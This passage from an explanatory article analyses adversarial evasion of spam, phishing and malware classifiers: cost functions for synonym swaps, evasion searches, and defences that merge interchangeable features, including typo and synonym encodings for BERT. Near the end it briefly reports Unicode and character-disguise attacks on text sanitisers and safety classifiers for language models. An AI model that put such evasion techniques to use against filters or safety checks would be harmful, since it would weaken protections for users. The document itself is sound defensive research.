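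The adapted search therefore checks whether a change is part of a swap before undoing it. A function called MatchClass counts the other words in the same class that changed in the opposite direction and subtracts the number that changed in the same direction. If the result is above 0, the search keeps the change. The count must exclude the word itself, although the cost formula requires each word to be in its own class.

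Suppose the current email contains both "cash" and "funds" in place of "money". The result for "cash" is 0, because "money" changed in the opposite direction and "funds" in the same direction, so the search can remove "cash". The result for "funds" then becomes 1, and the search keeps it as the replacement for "money". Like the cleaner version, this procedure counts the surplus word as a cost to remove, whereas the 2014 formula gives it a cost of 0.

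The full search repeats these steps until the email stops changing:

1. Undo each change that is not part of a swap, as long as the email still passes.
2. Try to replace two such changes with one new change, again keeping the result only if it passes.
3. If step 2 finds no replacement, try replacing any two changes with a new one, including changes that are part of swaps. The search does not run this step twice in a row without a successful replacement in step 2 in between.

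When every class has only one member, no change is part of a swap, and the search becomes the same as Lowd and Meek's.

The outcome can depend heavily on the starting email, which Li and Vorobeychik select at random from the legitimate ones. If the search in the running example starts from an email with "cash", "gratis" and "meeting", step 1 keeps both swaps and removes "meeting", which leaves an email that passes at no cost. If the starting email contains only "meeting", the search never introduces "cash" or "gratis" and ends with an evasion that costs 2. A defender who assumes a budget of 1 then wrongly counts the spam as caught.

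Step 3 can also make a good result worse, because it checks whether the email passes but not whether the cost has fallen. Starting from the email with "cash" and "gratis", it can restore "free", remove "gratis" and add "meeting". The new email scores 0 and still passes, but its cost has risen from 0 to 1.

The factor-of-2 guarantee for Lowd and Meek's search under uniform costs does not hold for equivalence-based costs. When the minimal evasion cost is 0, twice the minimum is also 0, so the search would have to find a zero-cost evasion to meet the guarantee. It fails to find one in the example that starts from "meeting".

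For a linear filter, a defender who uses the cleaner version with free swaps and unit weights doesn't need a search. The defender first replaces the words in each class of the ideal email with the same number of lowest-weight words from that class. This costs nothing and gives the lowest score that free swaps can reach. If the filter still blocks the email, the defender adds or deletes one word at a time until it passes, choosing the change that lowers the score most and keeping the lowest-weight words in each class. The number of additions and deletions is the exact minimal evasion cost. Other classifiers may require a heuristic search, and running it from several legitimate emails reduces the risk of missing a free swap.

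## How does the choice of cost function change the reported test error?

The cost function affects the adversarial test error only through each spam email's minimal evasion cost, which the defender compares with the spammer's budget. Switching from a distance-based to an equivalence-based cost can therefore change the outcome only for spam that the filter blocks in its original form.

### Lower costs cannot reduce the error

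Take one filter g, one budget B_c and two cost functions, and suppose that the first never gives a change a higher cost than the second does:

c_low(x', x^A) ≤ c_high(x', x^A) for every x' and x^A.

If a spammer can evade the filter under c_high, then some altered email x' passes the filter and satisfies c_high(x', x^A) ≤ B_c. Because c_low is never higher than c_high, x' also satisfies c_low(x', x^A) ≤ B_c. Every spam email that evades the filter under c_high therefore also evades it under c_low. Switching from c_high to c_low cannot reduce the false negatives and does not change the false positives, so the adversarial test error is at least as high under c_low.

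This argument applies to any classifier. It also covers attackers who gain new kinds of edit, because forbidding an edit amounts to giving it an infinite cost. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning for classifiers that detect phishing websites. Its simulated attackers can remove signs of phishing from a site but cannot add innocent-looking features. Allowing more edits could lower the minimal evasion cost but not raise it, so the classifiers would be at least as easy to evade.

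The guarantee covers switching from the distance-based cost to the cleaner version of the equivalence-based cost, but not to the formula printed in 2014.

### When a simulation can show the opposite

The proof assumes that attackers find an evasion within budget whenever one exists, but a heuristic search can fail to find one. Suppose an email's minimal evasion cost is 4 under the distance-based cost function and 3 under the equivalence-based one, and the budget is 5. The distance-based search might find the evasion that costs 4, while the equivalence-based search starts from a less helpful legitimate email and stops at an evasion that costs 6. The defender would then count the email as missed under the distance-based function but caught under the equivalence-based one, even though the latter assigns lower costs.

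A search that always finds an evasion with cost at most 1 + ε times the minimum limits this problem. If ε is 0.2 and the budget is 6, the search can miss an evasion within the budget only for emails whose minimal evasion cost is between 5 and 6.

The search that Li and Vorobeychik built for equivalence-based costs has no such guarantee, but a simple check can prevent the reversal. The defender calculates the equivalence-based cost of every evasion that the distance-based search found. Under the cleaner version, this cost is no higher than the distance, so the evasion is still within budget.

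Restarting the search from several starting points also helps. Li and Vorobeychik tested restarts with a different search method, which repeatedly picks a feature at random and changes it if that helps the attacker. The chance of missing the best attack fell quickly as they added restarts, and relatively few were enough.

Query limits can produce the same reversal, but the check is not appropriate there because an attacker who runs out of queries really does miss some evasions. Allagan and colleagues measured this effect by comparing an exact search with a query-limited greedy search. With a cost budget of 2, one of their classifiers, a set of decision trees trained in sequence, still blocked 22% of the phishing sites after the exact search. After the greedy search, it blocked 30% with 50 queries and 23% with 500. The error of 8 percentage points with 50 queries could hide a modest difference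 between two cost functions, but it fell to 1 point with 500.

Lower costs can also reduce the reported error when the attacker has no fixed budget. In the form they compute, Li and Vorobeychik's second attack model has the spammer minimise the email's score plus the cost. Suppose one altered email has a score of −1 and a cost of 3, while another has a score of 1 and a cost of 4. The spammer chooses the first, which passes the filter. If the second email's cost falls to 0, its total falls to 1, below the first email's total of 2. The spammer then prefers the second email, which the filter blocks, so the model has the spammer send the original instead. The reported error falls only because this simplified objective lets the spammer choose an email that fails.

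Comparisons should also use the same filter and the same emails. If a defender trains a separate filter against each cost function, either filter could have the higher error. Differences between samples can also matter. Allagan and colleagues used two lists of costs, one of which forbids some changes that the other allows at a high cost. With all features in use, they report a minimal evasion cost of at most 1 for 31% of sites under the looser list and 33% under the stricter one. An exact search on the same sites and classifier could not find more evasions under the stricter list, so the two figures probably come from different samples or classifiers.

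### The gap depends on the budget

The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. For an invented example, suppose that half of a test set is spam and that the filter blocks 4% of the legitimate email. The spam consists of ten emails, or ten equally common types of email, with these minimal evasion costs:

- **By distance:** 2, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 10, 12, 14, 18
- **By equivalence:** 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 12

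The false positives add 2 percentage points to the error because legitimate email makes up half of the test set. Each of the ten spam emails adds another 5 points if it evades the filter.

| Cost budget | Evasions by distance | Evasions by equivalence | Error by distance | Error by equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 12% | 37% |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | 32% | 47% |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 42% | 52% |
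| 20 | 10 | 10 | 52% | 52% |

The gap in test error between the two cost functions is 5 points at a budget of 1, rises to 25 points at a budget of 5, and disappears at a budget of 20. It comes entirely from emails that are within budget under the equivalence-based function but over budget under the distance-based one. At a budget of 5, there are five such emails, with distance-based costs of 6, 6, 8, 8 and 10. The gap is small at a very small budget because both functions rule out most evasions, and it disappears at a very large one because both allow them all.

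The average minimal evasion cost, unlike the test error, does not depend on the budget. In this example, it falls from 8.8 to 5.0. The two measures are related, because the gaps in error at every whole-number budget add up to 190 percentage points, which is the fall of 3.8 multiplied by the share of spam. But the average does not show at which budgets the gaps occur, so it can fall a lot while the error barely changes at the budget that the defender considers realistic.

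The budget must also mean the same thing under both functions. Halving every cost has the same effect as doubling the budget, so a difference in error could reflect only a change of units. Here, the distance with a budget of 10 gives the same 37% error as the equivalence-based cost with a budget of 5. With unit weights, though, both functions usually assign a cost of 1 to deleting a word without replacing it. A spammer with a budget of 5 would then accept losing five words under either function, so it is reasonable to compare the functions at equal budgets.

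Changing a cost matters only if it affects the attacker's lowest-cost way past the classifier. Allagan and colleagues show this with a standard dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features that can look like phishing, neutral or legitimate. They gave low costs to features that a phisher can change within a day, such as the site's links and security certificate, and high costs to features that take weeks to change, such as the age of the domain. For the sequence of decision trees, the median minimal evasion cost was 2. Doubling the low costs raised it to 4, but doubling the high costs left it at 2 because attackers rarely needed to change those features.

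If a filter gives the synonyms "money" and "cash" the same weight, the spammer gains nothing by swapping them, even if the swap has zero cost. An equivalence-based cost therefore raises the reported error most when the filter gives interchangeable words very different weights.

### The 2014 experiments

Li and Vorobeychik compared the two cost functions on three data sets. Enron contains spam and emails from the energy company of that name. Ling-spam combines spam with messages from a linguistics mailing list. The third, which they call UCI, comes from the University of California, Irvine's data repository and contains internet advertisements that the classifier has to separate from other content. They used five-fold cross-validation, training and testing each classifier five times on different divisions of the data.

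| Data set | Training examples | Test examples | Malicious share | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 3,172 | 2,000 | 1/2 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 | 289 | 1/6 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI (advertisements) | 476 | 119 | 4/5 | 5 to 200 |

The share of malicious examples in a data set limits how much evasion can add to the test error. If 60% of the malicious examples evade a classifier that would otherwise have caught them, the error rises by 30 percentage points on Enron, 10 on Ling-spam and 48 on the advertisements. An attack that succeeds equally often on two data sets can therefore look serious on one and minor on the other.

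Li and Vorobeychik's later article, published in 2018, uses the name "UCI" for a different data set of 4,601 emails, so results under that name are not comparable between the two papers. The article gives the spam share as about 30%, but the documentation on OpenML, a public repository of data sets, lists 1,813 spam and 2,788 other emails, or 39.4% spam.

The 2014 experiments tested naive Bayes, a neural network and two support vector machines. A support vector machine separates the two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. One of the two machines used a straight boundary, and the other used a radial basis function, which allows a curved one.

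Li and Vorobeychik varied the number of features for each classifier. They ranked the features by the difference between how often each appears in malicious and benign examples, then kept the top n. For example, a word that appears in 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate email scores 0.30, while one that appears in 3% of spam and 1% of legitimate email scores 0.02. They used the same ranking for every classifier and cost function, which kept the comparison uniform.

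Li and Vorobeychik then simulated attackers with their adapted version of Lowd and Meek's search, using the two-letter equivalence classes in the main experiments. They told the reviewers that these attackers could make unlimited queries, although this does not make the search exact.

On the Enron data, attack costs were significantly lower under the equivalence-based cost function than under the distance-based one, and the difference grew with the size of the equivalence classes. Li and Vorobeychik concluded that attackers who can substitute features will stay within budget far more often, and that a distance-based model significantly underestimates these attackers.

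They also compared the error under attack with the ordinary cross-validation error for different numbers of features. Evasion could account for most of the test error when much of the data was malicious, and substitution could increase the error further. They concluded that a defender who expects attacks should generally use more features than one who does not.

The paper presents these results as graphs, and its text gives no error rates or attack costs. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect better than any particular estimate of its size. They also used the printed formula and a heuristic search, so the definitions do not guarantee the observed increases in error.

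### Larger equivalence classes

In the appendix to their 2018 article, Li and Vorobeychik use the Enron data to compare the distance-based cost with three versions of the equivalence-based cost, which allow changes of up to two, three and four letters. They report that substitution attacks substantially raise the test error of the same four classifiers and that the attacks become more powerful as the equivalence classes grow.

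Under the cleaner version of the cost, this direction would be guaranteed. Every swap that is free with a two-letter limit is also free with a three-letter limit, so larger classes can only lower costs. The experiment's more informative result is that the error changes substantially with class size. The choice of classes is therefore still important for a defender who uses the equivalence-based cost function.

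The larger classes also include less realistic substitutions. With a limit of four letters, any four-letter word can become any other, so "cash" could become "free". Some of the additional error probably comes from swaps that would ruin the spammer's message.

A reviewer of the 2014 paper asked whether one- or two-letter changes reasonably approximated more sophisticated substitutions. Li and Vorobeychik answered that they meant the experiments to illustrate the general idea, and that comparing different substitution attacks was beyond the paper's scope. The results therefore show what happens when certain swaps have zero cost, but not which swaps real spammers would accept.

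### Evasion as a third source of error

Removing features is standard practice in machine learning because it can prevent overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental patterns in its training data. Error is usually divided into bias, which results from the limits of the model (such as having too few features to distinguish spam from other email), and variance, which results from overfitting. Using fewer features tends to increase bias and reduce variance, so the best number of features is often somewhere in the middle.

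Li and Vorobeychik describe evasion as a third source of error. For attackers who know the classifier, the contribution is easy to separate from the rest:

adversarial test error = ordinary test error + (number of malicious emails that the filter blocks unaltered but that have an evasion within budget) / m,

where m is the number of emails in the test set. In the ten-email example, the ordinary error is 2%, and evasion adds 35 percentage points by equivalence at a budget of 5.

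Bias and variance describe performance on new data of the same kind as the training data, but in an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data in response to the classifier. Cross-validation on unaltered emails can't measure the error this causes, so the number of features it selects may work well only without an adversary.

Removing features can make evasion easier because some substitutes are no longer among the classifier's features. Suppose a filter gives "money" and "cash" a weight of 3 each, "free" and "gratis" a weight of 2 each, and "meeting" a weight of −2. An ideal email with "money" and "free" scores 5. Substituting "cash" and "gratis" leaves the score unchanged, so the spammer has to make two other changes, such as deleting both words. The minimal evasion cost is 2 under either cost function.

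Now suppose the defender removes "cash" and "gratis" from the filter's vocabulary, perhaps because they are rare in the training data. Replacing "money" and "free" with these words lowers the score to 0, and the email passes. The minimal evasion cost is still 2 under the distance-based cost function, but it falls to 0 under the equivalence-based one. With a budget of 1, only a defender who uses the equivalence-based cost would see that removing the two words lets the spam through.

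The ranking in the 2014 experiments makes this problem more likely, because rare words have low scores even if they are strong signs of spam. Misspellings and unusual synonyms are often rare, so they are among the first features removed. Keeping more features does not stop a spammer from using a spelling that never appeared in the training data, because the classifier has not learned a weight for it. The defender can instead treat interchangeable words as a single feature before training.

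### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer found the experiments unconvincing because, at the same cost budget, the equivalence-based cost did not seem to degrade the classifiers much more than the distance-based cost did. Li and Vorobeychik agreed that the impact was smaller in the main experiments, where attackers could change only one or two letters. They said the difference tended to be greatest at a budget of 5. A much smaller budget did not allow effective attacks under either function, and a large one allowed them under both.

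The ten-email example shows the same pattern, so the gap can be small at some budgets even when attack costs are much lower. But this reply also implies that if spammers' real budgets are very high or very low, choosing the equivalence-based cost function may barely change the reported error. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledged that nobody knew how to set the budget in practice, and suggested that estimating how an email's content affects its response rate would help.

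Another reviewer doubted that attacks changed the best number of features, seeing no clear shift towards using more in most of the graphs, and asked whether the third kind of error really existed. The researchers replied that many of the curves had a nearly flat region. For these, they chose the smallest number of features that reached the minimum cross-validation error, and said that the shift was then easier to see in most cases, "at least to us". They did not claim that the shift always occurred, and pointed to a case with a budget of 5 where evasion did not seem to matter for choosing features.

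The reply does not fully settle the matter, because a tiny difference in error can move the lowest point of a nearly flat curve a long way. With 2,000 test emails, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is only two emails. A shift in the lowest point from 100 features to 500 could therefore be due to chance, and using 100 features would hardly be worse.

The reviewer's two doubts are separate. Evasion adds to the error whenever an attacker can get a blocked email through within budget. This additional error changes the best number of features only if it varies enough with the number of features. If evasion added 20 percentage points to every classifier's error, the best number of features would stay the same. The experiments support the claim that evasion adds error more strongly than the claim that defenders should respond by using more features.

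The same reviewer thought evasion would obviously cause much of the error if there was a lot of malicious activity, and asked whether bias and variance were really small by comparison. Li and Vorobeychik replied that this depended on the setting, but that in many of their graphs evasion caused several times as much error.

### Choosing features with an attacker in mind

Later research suggests that the choice of features matters as well as their number. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, cite the 2014 paper among the evidence that removing features can make a classifier easier to evade. Their method keeps the number of features small but selects them for security as well as accuracy. It scores a set of features θ by

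G(θ) + λ S(θ).

G is the classifier's accuracy without attacks, and S is its "hardness of evasion", the average minimal evasion cost of the malicious examples. The parameter λ sets the weight of S. The method either starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that gives the best total, or starts with all of them and removes one at a time. At each step, the defender must train classifiers and simulate attacks on them, so the method takes longer than ordinary feature selection.

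For spam, the researchers used 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails from 2007. They reduced the vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 without a significant loss of accuracy, which helps explain why defenders find feature reduction attractive. They then used their method and an ordinary one to select subsets of these words for a linear support vector machine. The cost function was the number of changed words, with a limit of up to 20 per email. They set each filter to block 1% of legitimate email.

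The two methods performed similarly without attacks. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more spam in all the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report, which used 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. This was true whether attackers knew the filter or had to train an imitation of it on 500 emails. But attackers could still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words, even when they had only the imitation.

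These results support the 2014 paper's broader point that features chosen only for accuracy can leave a classifier vulnerable. They also show that a defender can improve security without adding features. But Zhang and colleagues did not test free swaps, so their results don't show how well the method would work against a spammer who uses synonyms. Their distance treats misspelling "cheap" as removing the word, at a cost of 1, so the method could give a high security score to a set of words with easy substitutes outside the vocabulary.

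Their second experiment, on malicious PDF files, shows how the assumed costs can influence which features are useful. Each feature is the number of times a certain keyword appears in the file. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, so the researchers allowed attackers only to add keywords. The method then mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files. Because attackers could not remove these keywords, they had more difficulty imitating a legitimate file. The method did better than ordinary feature selection in most cases, although few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier.

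Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler measure of security, based on how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weights over the features. Across 200 spam classifiers, this measure had almost no correlation with how hard the classifiers were to evade. They suggest this is because the measure ignores the data, including which words the spam contains. The condition for linear filters under a distance implies that spreading the weights can still protect a particular email, but a defender cannot rely on evenness alone to tell which filter is safer.

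Allagan and colleagues found that using fewer features can sometimes make evasion harder. They compared all 30 website features with a set of eight that were mostly difficult to change. With the eight features, attackers under the stricter cost list could not evade three of the four classifiers for 17% to 19% of the sites. With all 30, they could evade every classifier for every site tested, because the additional features gave them more low-cost ways to make a phishing site look legitimate.

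The smaller set lowered accuracy without attacks from between 95% and 97% to about 90% for those three classifiers. It still included one easily changed feature, the security certificate, and nearly all the lowest-cost evasions began by changing it. A set of seven features that were all easy to change did worst, with a median minimal evasion cost of 1 instead of 2. Adding features can therefore help a defender by covering the attacker's substitutes, or harm them by giving the attacker more signals to manipulate. Which effect is larger depends on the costs of changing those features.

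## What happens if interchangeable features are merged before training?

Replacing "money" with "cash" helps a spammer only if the filter treats the two words differently. A defender can prevent this by giving the filter the same input whichever of the two words an email contains. Li and Vorobeychik proposed this defence in 2014 and called it equivalence-based classification. The defender divides the features into equivalence classes, replaces each class with a single meta-feature, and trains an ordinary classifier on the meta-features.

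If the original features record whether each word is present, the meta-feature is 1 when the email contains any word from the class. If they record word frequencies, the meta-feature is the total frequency for the class. This choice affects how much a spammer can gain by padding. Suppose "meeting" and "appointment" form a class with a weight of −2. With a presence meta-feature, adding both words lowers the score by 2, the same as adding just one. With a total, adding both lowers it by 4, and each further word from the class lowers it again.

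A defender who starts from overlapping neighbourhoods first has to divide them into separate classes.

### The five-word filter after merging

In the running example, "money" and "cash" become one meta-feature, "free" and "gratis" become another, and "meeting" stays as it is. Suppose training gives the two meta-features weights of 3 and 2, the weights "money" and "free" had before.

| Edit to the ideal email | Score before merging | Score after merging |
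|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Replace "money" with "cash" and "free" with "gratis" | 0 | 5 |
| Replace "money" with "cash", add "meeting" | 0 | 3 |
| Delete "money", add "meeting" | 0 | 0 |
| Delete "money" and "free" | 0 | 0 |

After interchangeable features are merged, swapping one for another no longer changes the classifier's score, but an attacker can still evade the classifier by deleting words or adding innocent ones. The minimal evasion cost is now 2 under both cost functions. Before merging, it was 2 under the distance-based function and 0 under the equivalence-based function, which treats swaps as free.

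Merging may also lower the weights. Suppose "money" appears in 30% of spam and 2% of legitimate email, "cash" appears in 10% of each, and no email contains both. "Money" is 15 times as common in spam as in legitimate email, but the merged feature appears in 40% of spam and 12% of legitimate email, a ratio of only 3.3. If both merged weights fell to 1, the ideal email would score 2, and adding "meeting" would get it past the filter at a cost of 1. Merging would still make the filter harder to evade for a spammer who can swap words freely, but easier for one who can't.

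### Why the two cost functions agree

The agreement in this example holds more generally. Every email has the same minimal evasion cost under the weighted distance d and under the cleaner equivalence-based cost c with free swaps if two conditions hold. The filter's label must depend only on how many words from each class an email contains, and all the words in a class must cost the same to add or delete. Both kinds of meta-feature meet the first condition. Li and Vorobeychik do not state this general result, but it has a short proof.

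1. Since c is never higher than d, the minimum under c cannot be higher than the minimum under d.
2. Let x' be a lowest-cost evasion under c. By the definition of c, free swaps can turn the ideal instance x^A into some vector z such that c(x', x^A) = d(x', z).
3. Swaps preserve the number of words from each class, so exchanging the roles of words within classes can turn z back into x^A. Call this exchange π, and apply it to x' as well.
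4. The new vector π(x') has as many words from each class as x' does, so it also passes the filter. Because weights are equal within each class, d(π(x'), x^A) = d(π(x'), π(z)) = d(x', z). The distance therefore allows an evasion at the same cost.

For example, a spammer might replace "free" with "gratis", delete "money" and add "meeting". Exchanging "free" and "gratis" throughout turns the spammer's email into one with "free" and "meeting". Both emails score 0. The second email's distance from the ideal email is 2, which equals the first email's cost when swapping interchangeable words has zero cost.

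The result also holds when the cost of a swap is between zero and the cost of a separate deletion and addition, because the cost function then lies between c and d and gives the same minimum. A defender who merges features therefore doesn't have to estimate how much a synonym hurts the spammer. However, the result doesn't extend to the formula printed in 2014, and it fails if the spammer knows a substitute that the defender left out of the class.

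### The 2014 results

Li and Vorobeychik tested merging against an ordinary support vector machine and two earlier methods that train a filter as a game against a predicted attacker. Attackers had a cost budget of 5 and a query budget of 5 in one comparison, and budgets of 20 and 10 in the other. On the Enron emails, merging often produced a significantly lower error than both game-based methods, although its only model of the attacker is the list of classes.

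Merging did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even the ordinary support vector machine had a fairly low error. This is possibly because only a sixth of those emails are spam, so preventing evasion can lower the error only slightly, while merging may cause errors on the other five-sixths, which are legitimate. Li and Vorobeychik say only that the method's performance depends on the data.

This test is also weak because its attackers could make only five or ten queries. Lowd and Meek's simulated attackers typically needed thousands to find a low-cost evasion, so attackers with such small budgets would have missed many that existed.

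### The lost misspelling

Merging "clearance" with "claerance" stops a spammer from gaining by switching between them, but it also discards evidence. Few legitimate senders write "claerance", so the misspelling is a sign of spam.

Suppose 30 emails differ only in how they spell this word. Of the 10 with "claerance", 9 are spam, and of the 20 with "clearance", 5 are spam. A filter with a separate feature for each spelling blocks the emails with the misspelling and lets the others through. If the features are merged, the filter has to treat all 30 emails alike, and it makes fewer mistakes by letting them through, because 16 are legitimate.

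| Filter | Correct if spammers don't adapt | Correct if all spammers swap freely |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Merged feature | 16 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

If spammers switch freely between spellings and the filter allows one of them, they will all use that one. Blocking the other spelling then catches only legitimate email. The misspelling therefore doesn't help the filter catch spammers who adapt, and merging makes the filter worse only against those who don't. In this example, merging is worthwhile only if more than eight of the nine "claerance" spammers would switch.

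### Merging typos

Later researchers applied the same idea to neural networks. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defends against an attacker who can put one typo in every word of a sentence, as long as the word's first and last letters stay the same. Even a four-word sentence can then have hundreds of millions of variants. The defence sorts 100,000 common words into groups and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its group before the text reaches the classifier. It assigns a typo to the most frequent word that could have produced it, so it also covers misspellings absent from the training data.

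They tried two ways of forming groups. One joins all words linked by a chain of shared typos. This puts "at" and "about" together through the rarer word "abet", although no single typo could come from both. The other starts with every word on its own and merges groups as long as this raises

Φ = γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab.

Stability (Stab) is higher when a word's possible typos fall into fewer groups. Fidelity (Fid) is higher when frequent words are in different groups. The parameter γ balances the two, and the researchers used 0.3. Under this method, some words have typos in more than one group, but a sentence usually has few possible encodings, so the defender can check them all.

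The researchers combined both methods with BERT, a widely used language model, and averaged its accuracy over six language tasks:

| System | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT with chained groups | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first two figures under attack are upper limits because they come from a heuristic search that may have missed successful typos. The figures for the merged systems account for every allowed typo.

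Merging lowered BERT's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points without attacks and raised it by at least 64.7 points under attack. If all mistakes matter equally, the balanced groups are better whenever attackers alter more than about 13.5% of inputs. The loss without attacks varied by task; it was 3.9 points for recognising paraphrases and 15.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jones and colleagues also tested an attacker who can rearrange a word's inner letters in any order. These attacks cut BERT's accuracy to 15.7%, but BERT with chained groups was still 81.4% accurate. The smaller loss makes sense because rearrangement creates true equivalence classes. Two words share a variant only if they have the same first and last letters and the same inner letters, so chaining cannot join words like "at" and "about".

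### Merging synonyms

The Synonym Encoding Method, which Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, merges words by meaning. It represents words as points in a space where synonyms are close together, then goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. A word without a code takes the code of its nearest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if none does, and then shares this code with any synonyms that still lack one. The method considers at most ten synonyms per word, all within a fixed distance.

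On a set of film reviews, a standard recurrent neural network classified 87.3% correctly without attacks, but only 2.2% under the most effective of three synonym attacks. With the encoding, it classified 86.8% correctly without attacks and at least 72.2% under each attack. BERT's accuracy on the same reviews fell from 92.3% to as low as 24.5% without the encoding, but only from 89.5% to 89.3% with it. These results are less certain than those for typos because the researchers used heuristic searches to attack 200 examples per model and data set, and a stronger search might find more evasions.

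Some evasions remain because close synonyms can get different codes. Widening the allowed distance groups more synonyms, but accuracy under attack peaked at a distance of 0.5 and then fell as the groups began to include words with different meanings. The small loss of accuracy without attacks suggests that judging a review or identifying a news topic rarely depends on the choice between two synonyms. Merging may reduce accuracy more in spam filtering if spammers favour particular words or spellings.

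### When merging costs nothing under attack

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, determined when the benefits of merging outweigh its drawbacks. Their attacker can apply any number of transformations from an allowed list, such as replacing one program command with an equivalent one. Their defence, normalise-and-predict, converts each input to a standard form before both training and classification. A simple case is replacing every word with a fixed member of its equivalence class.

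A classifier resists such an attacker on every input if and only if no allowed transformation changes the label it assigns. This condition is very demanding when transformations work in only one direction. If a spammer can add words freely, padding can turn a spam email and a legitimate one into the same long email, so the filter would have to give every email the same label to meet the condition.

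Reversible transformations, by contrast, create equivalence groups, which are sets of inputs where the attacker can turn any member into any other. Wang and colleagues prove that at least one classifier with the highest possible accuracy under attack gives each group a single label. If a classifier gives members of a group different labels, an attacker who starts from any member, or from any input that can be turned into a member, can reach a wrong label. The classifier already has zero accuracy under attack on those inputs, so giving the whole group one label cannot reduce its accuracy under attack.

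Merging can still lower accuracy when there is no attack. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the best accuracy a merged classifier can achieve as the sum, over all merged sets, of the share of all inputs that are in the set and have its most common label. Allowing another transformation can join two sets, which lowers this sum if their most common labels differ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the "claerance" example, they differ, and the number of correct decisions falls from 24 to 16.

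Wang and colleagues tested the method on a malware detector that records which of 22,761 system functions a Windows program calls. They merged nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions into presence features, as in equivalence-based classification. Merging does not stop attackers from adding unnecessary calls, so the researchers also trained the merged detector on examples of that attack.

| Detector | Malware missed without attack | Malware missed under attack | Harmless programs flagged |
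|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Trained on simulated attacks only | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Merged, then trained on added calls | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

Training on simulated attacks alone worked less well, mainly because one attack that searches through substitutes was too slow to include in training. Merging removes those substitutes without any search. If a program uses n functions and each has k interchangeable versions, all k^n combinations have the same merged features.

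In a second experiment, researchers used 1,632 C++ files to test how well classifiers could identify which of 204 programmers had written a piece of code. They normalised 35 transformations, such as turning one kind of loop into another. A neural network's accuracy without attacks fell from 88.4% to 78.7%, but its accuracy under attack rose from 21.1% to 71.2%. When attackers could also use seven transformations that the defence did not cover, accuracy dropped to 49.9%.

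### Recent successors

Incomplete lists of interchangeable features remain a problem. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares two sanitisers, programs that clean up text before a language model reads it. One, which its developers finalised before seeing the test attacks, reduced the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 23.7%. The other, which they wrote knowing the types of attack, reduced it to 1.5%. A defender who merges only the substitutes seen so far is closer to the first case.

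*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish text, also standardises characters, for example by replacing Greek and Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble. Disguising text in six ways changed 8.7% of its predictions without this step and 3.0% with it. Its developers generated the disguises themselves and caution that the test does not cover attackers who adapt to the defence.

The timing of the merge can matter too. In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-generated text did better when its developers trained it on raw text and standardised characters only at the time of use. Standardising the training text as well removed disguised examples the detector could learn from. Merging only at the time of use doesn't recover the lost misspelling in a bag-of-words filter, because if the defender corrects "claerance" before classification, the filter never uses the weight it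 learned for that spelling.

Other research keeps the words separate and tries to certify that no combination of synonyms changes the label. *S-GBT* (2026) gives each word its own set of nearby substitutes, so it can handle overlapping neighbourhoods without chaining them. *CluCERT* (2025) generates synonym variants of a text, clusters them by meaning, and uses a majority vote among a language model's answers to calculate how much substitution is possible without changing the label. Certification can keep distinctions that merging would erase, but the defender has to check each input. A merged filter doesn't need this check for swaps within its classes because it ignores them by design.

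### A floor on evasion costs

Once swaps stop working, the attacker turns to the next cheapest change. Allagan and colleagues argue from their phishing data that such changes limit robustness whichever learning algorithm the defender uses. Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest change to one feature. If a share α of detected phishing sites can evade the classifier with a single change at this cost, then at least that share have a minimal evasion cost of at most c_min. If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c_min.

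The proof follows directly from the definitions, so how much the result matters depends on how large α is in practice. The researchers trained logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted decision trees on the 30 website features. They calculated exact evasion costs for 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. Accuracy without attacks ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median minimal evasion cost was 2 for every classifier. Changes to three features made up 82% to 96% of the edits in the lowest-cost evasions.

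Raising the cost of the easily changed features increased the median in proportion, up to 8 for one set of boosted trees when those costs were quadrupled. Making only the security certificate harder to change raised the median from 2 to 3 for the set of eight mostly high-cost features. With all 30 features, the median stayed at 2 because attackers could make other low-cost changes.

The researchers conclude that only different features or higher costs can lift the limit, but the proposition does not fully support this, because the share α depends on the classifier as well as the costs. A classifier that flags every site is useless but has an α of zero, and one that ignores the easily changed features also avoids the limit. With all 30 features, fewer than half of the sites could evade detection at a cost of 1, so the proposition implies nothing about the median. The median of 2 shared by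 four classifiers is an experimental finding from an old data set that lacks many modern signals. The proposition implies a median of at most 1 only for the seven easily changed features, where the share was 62%.

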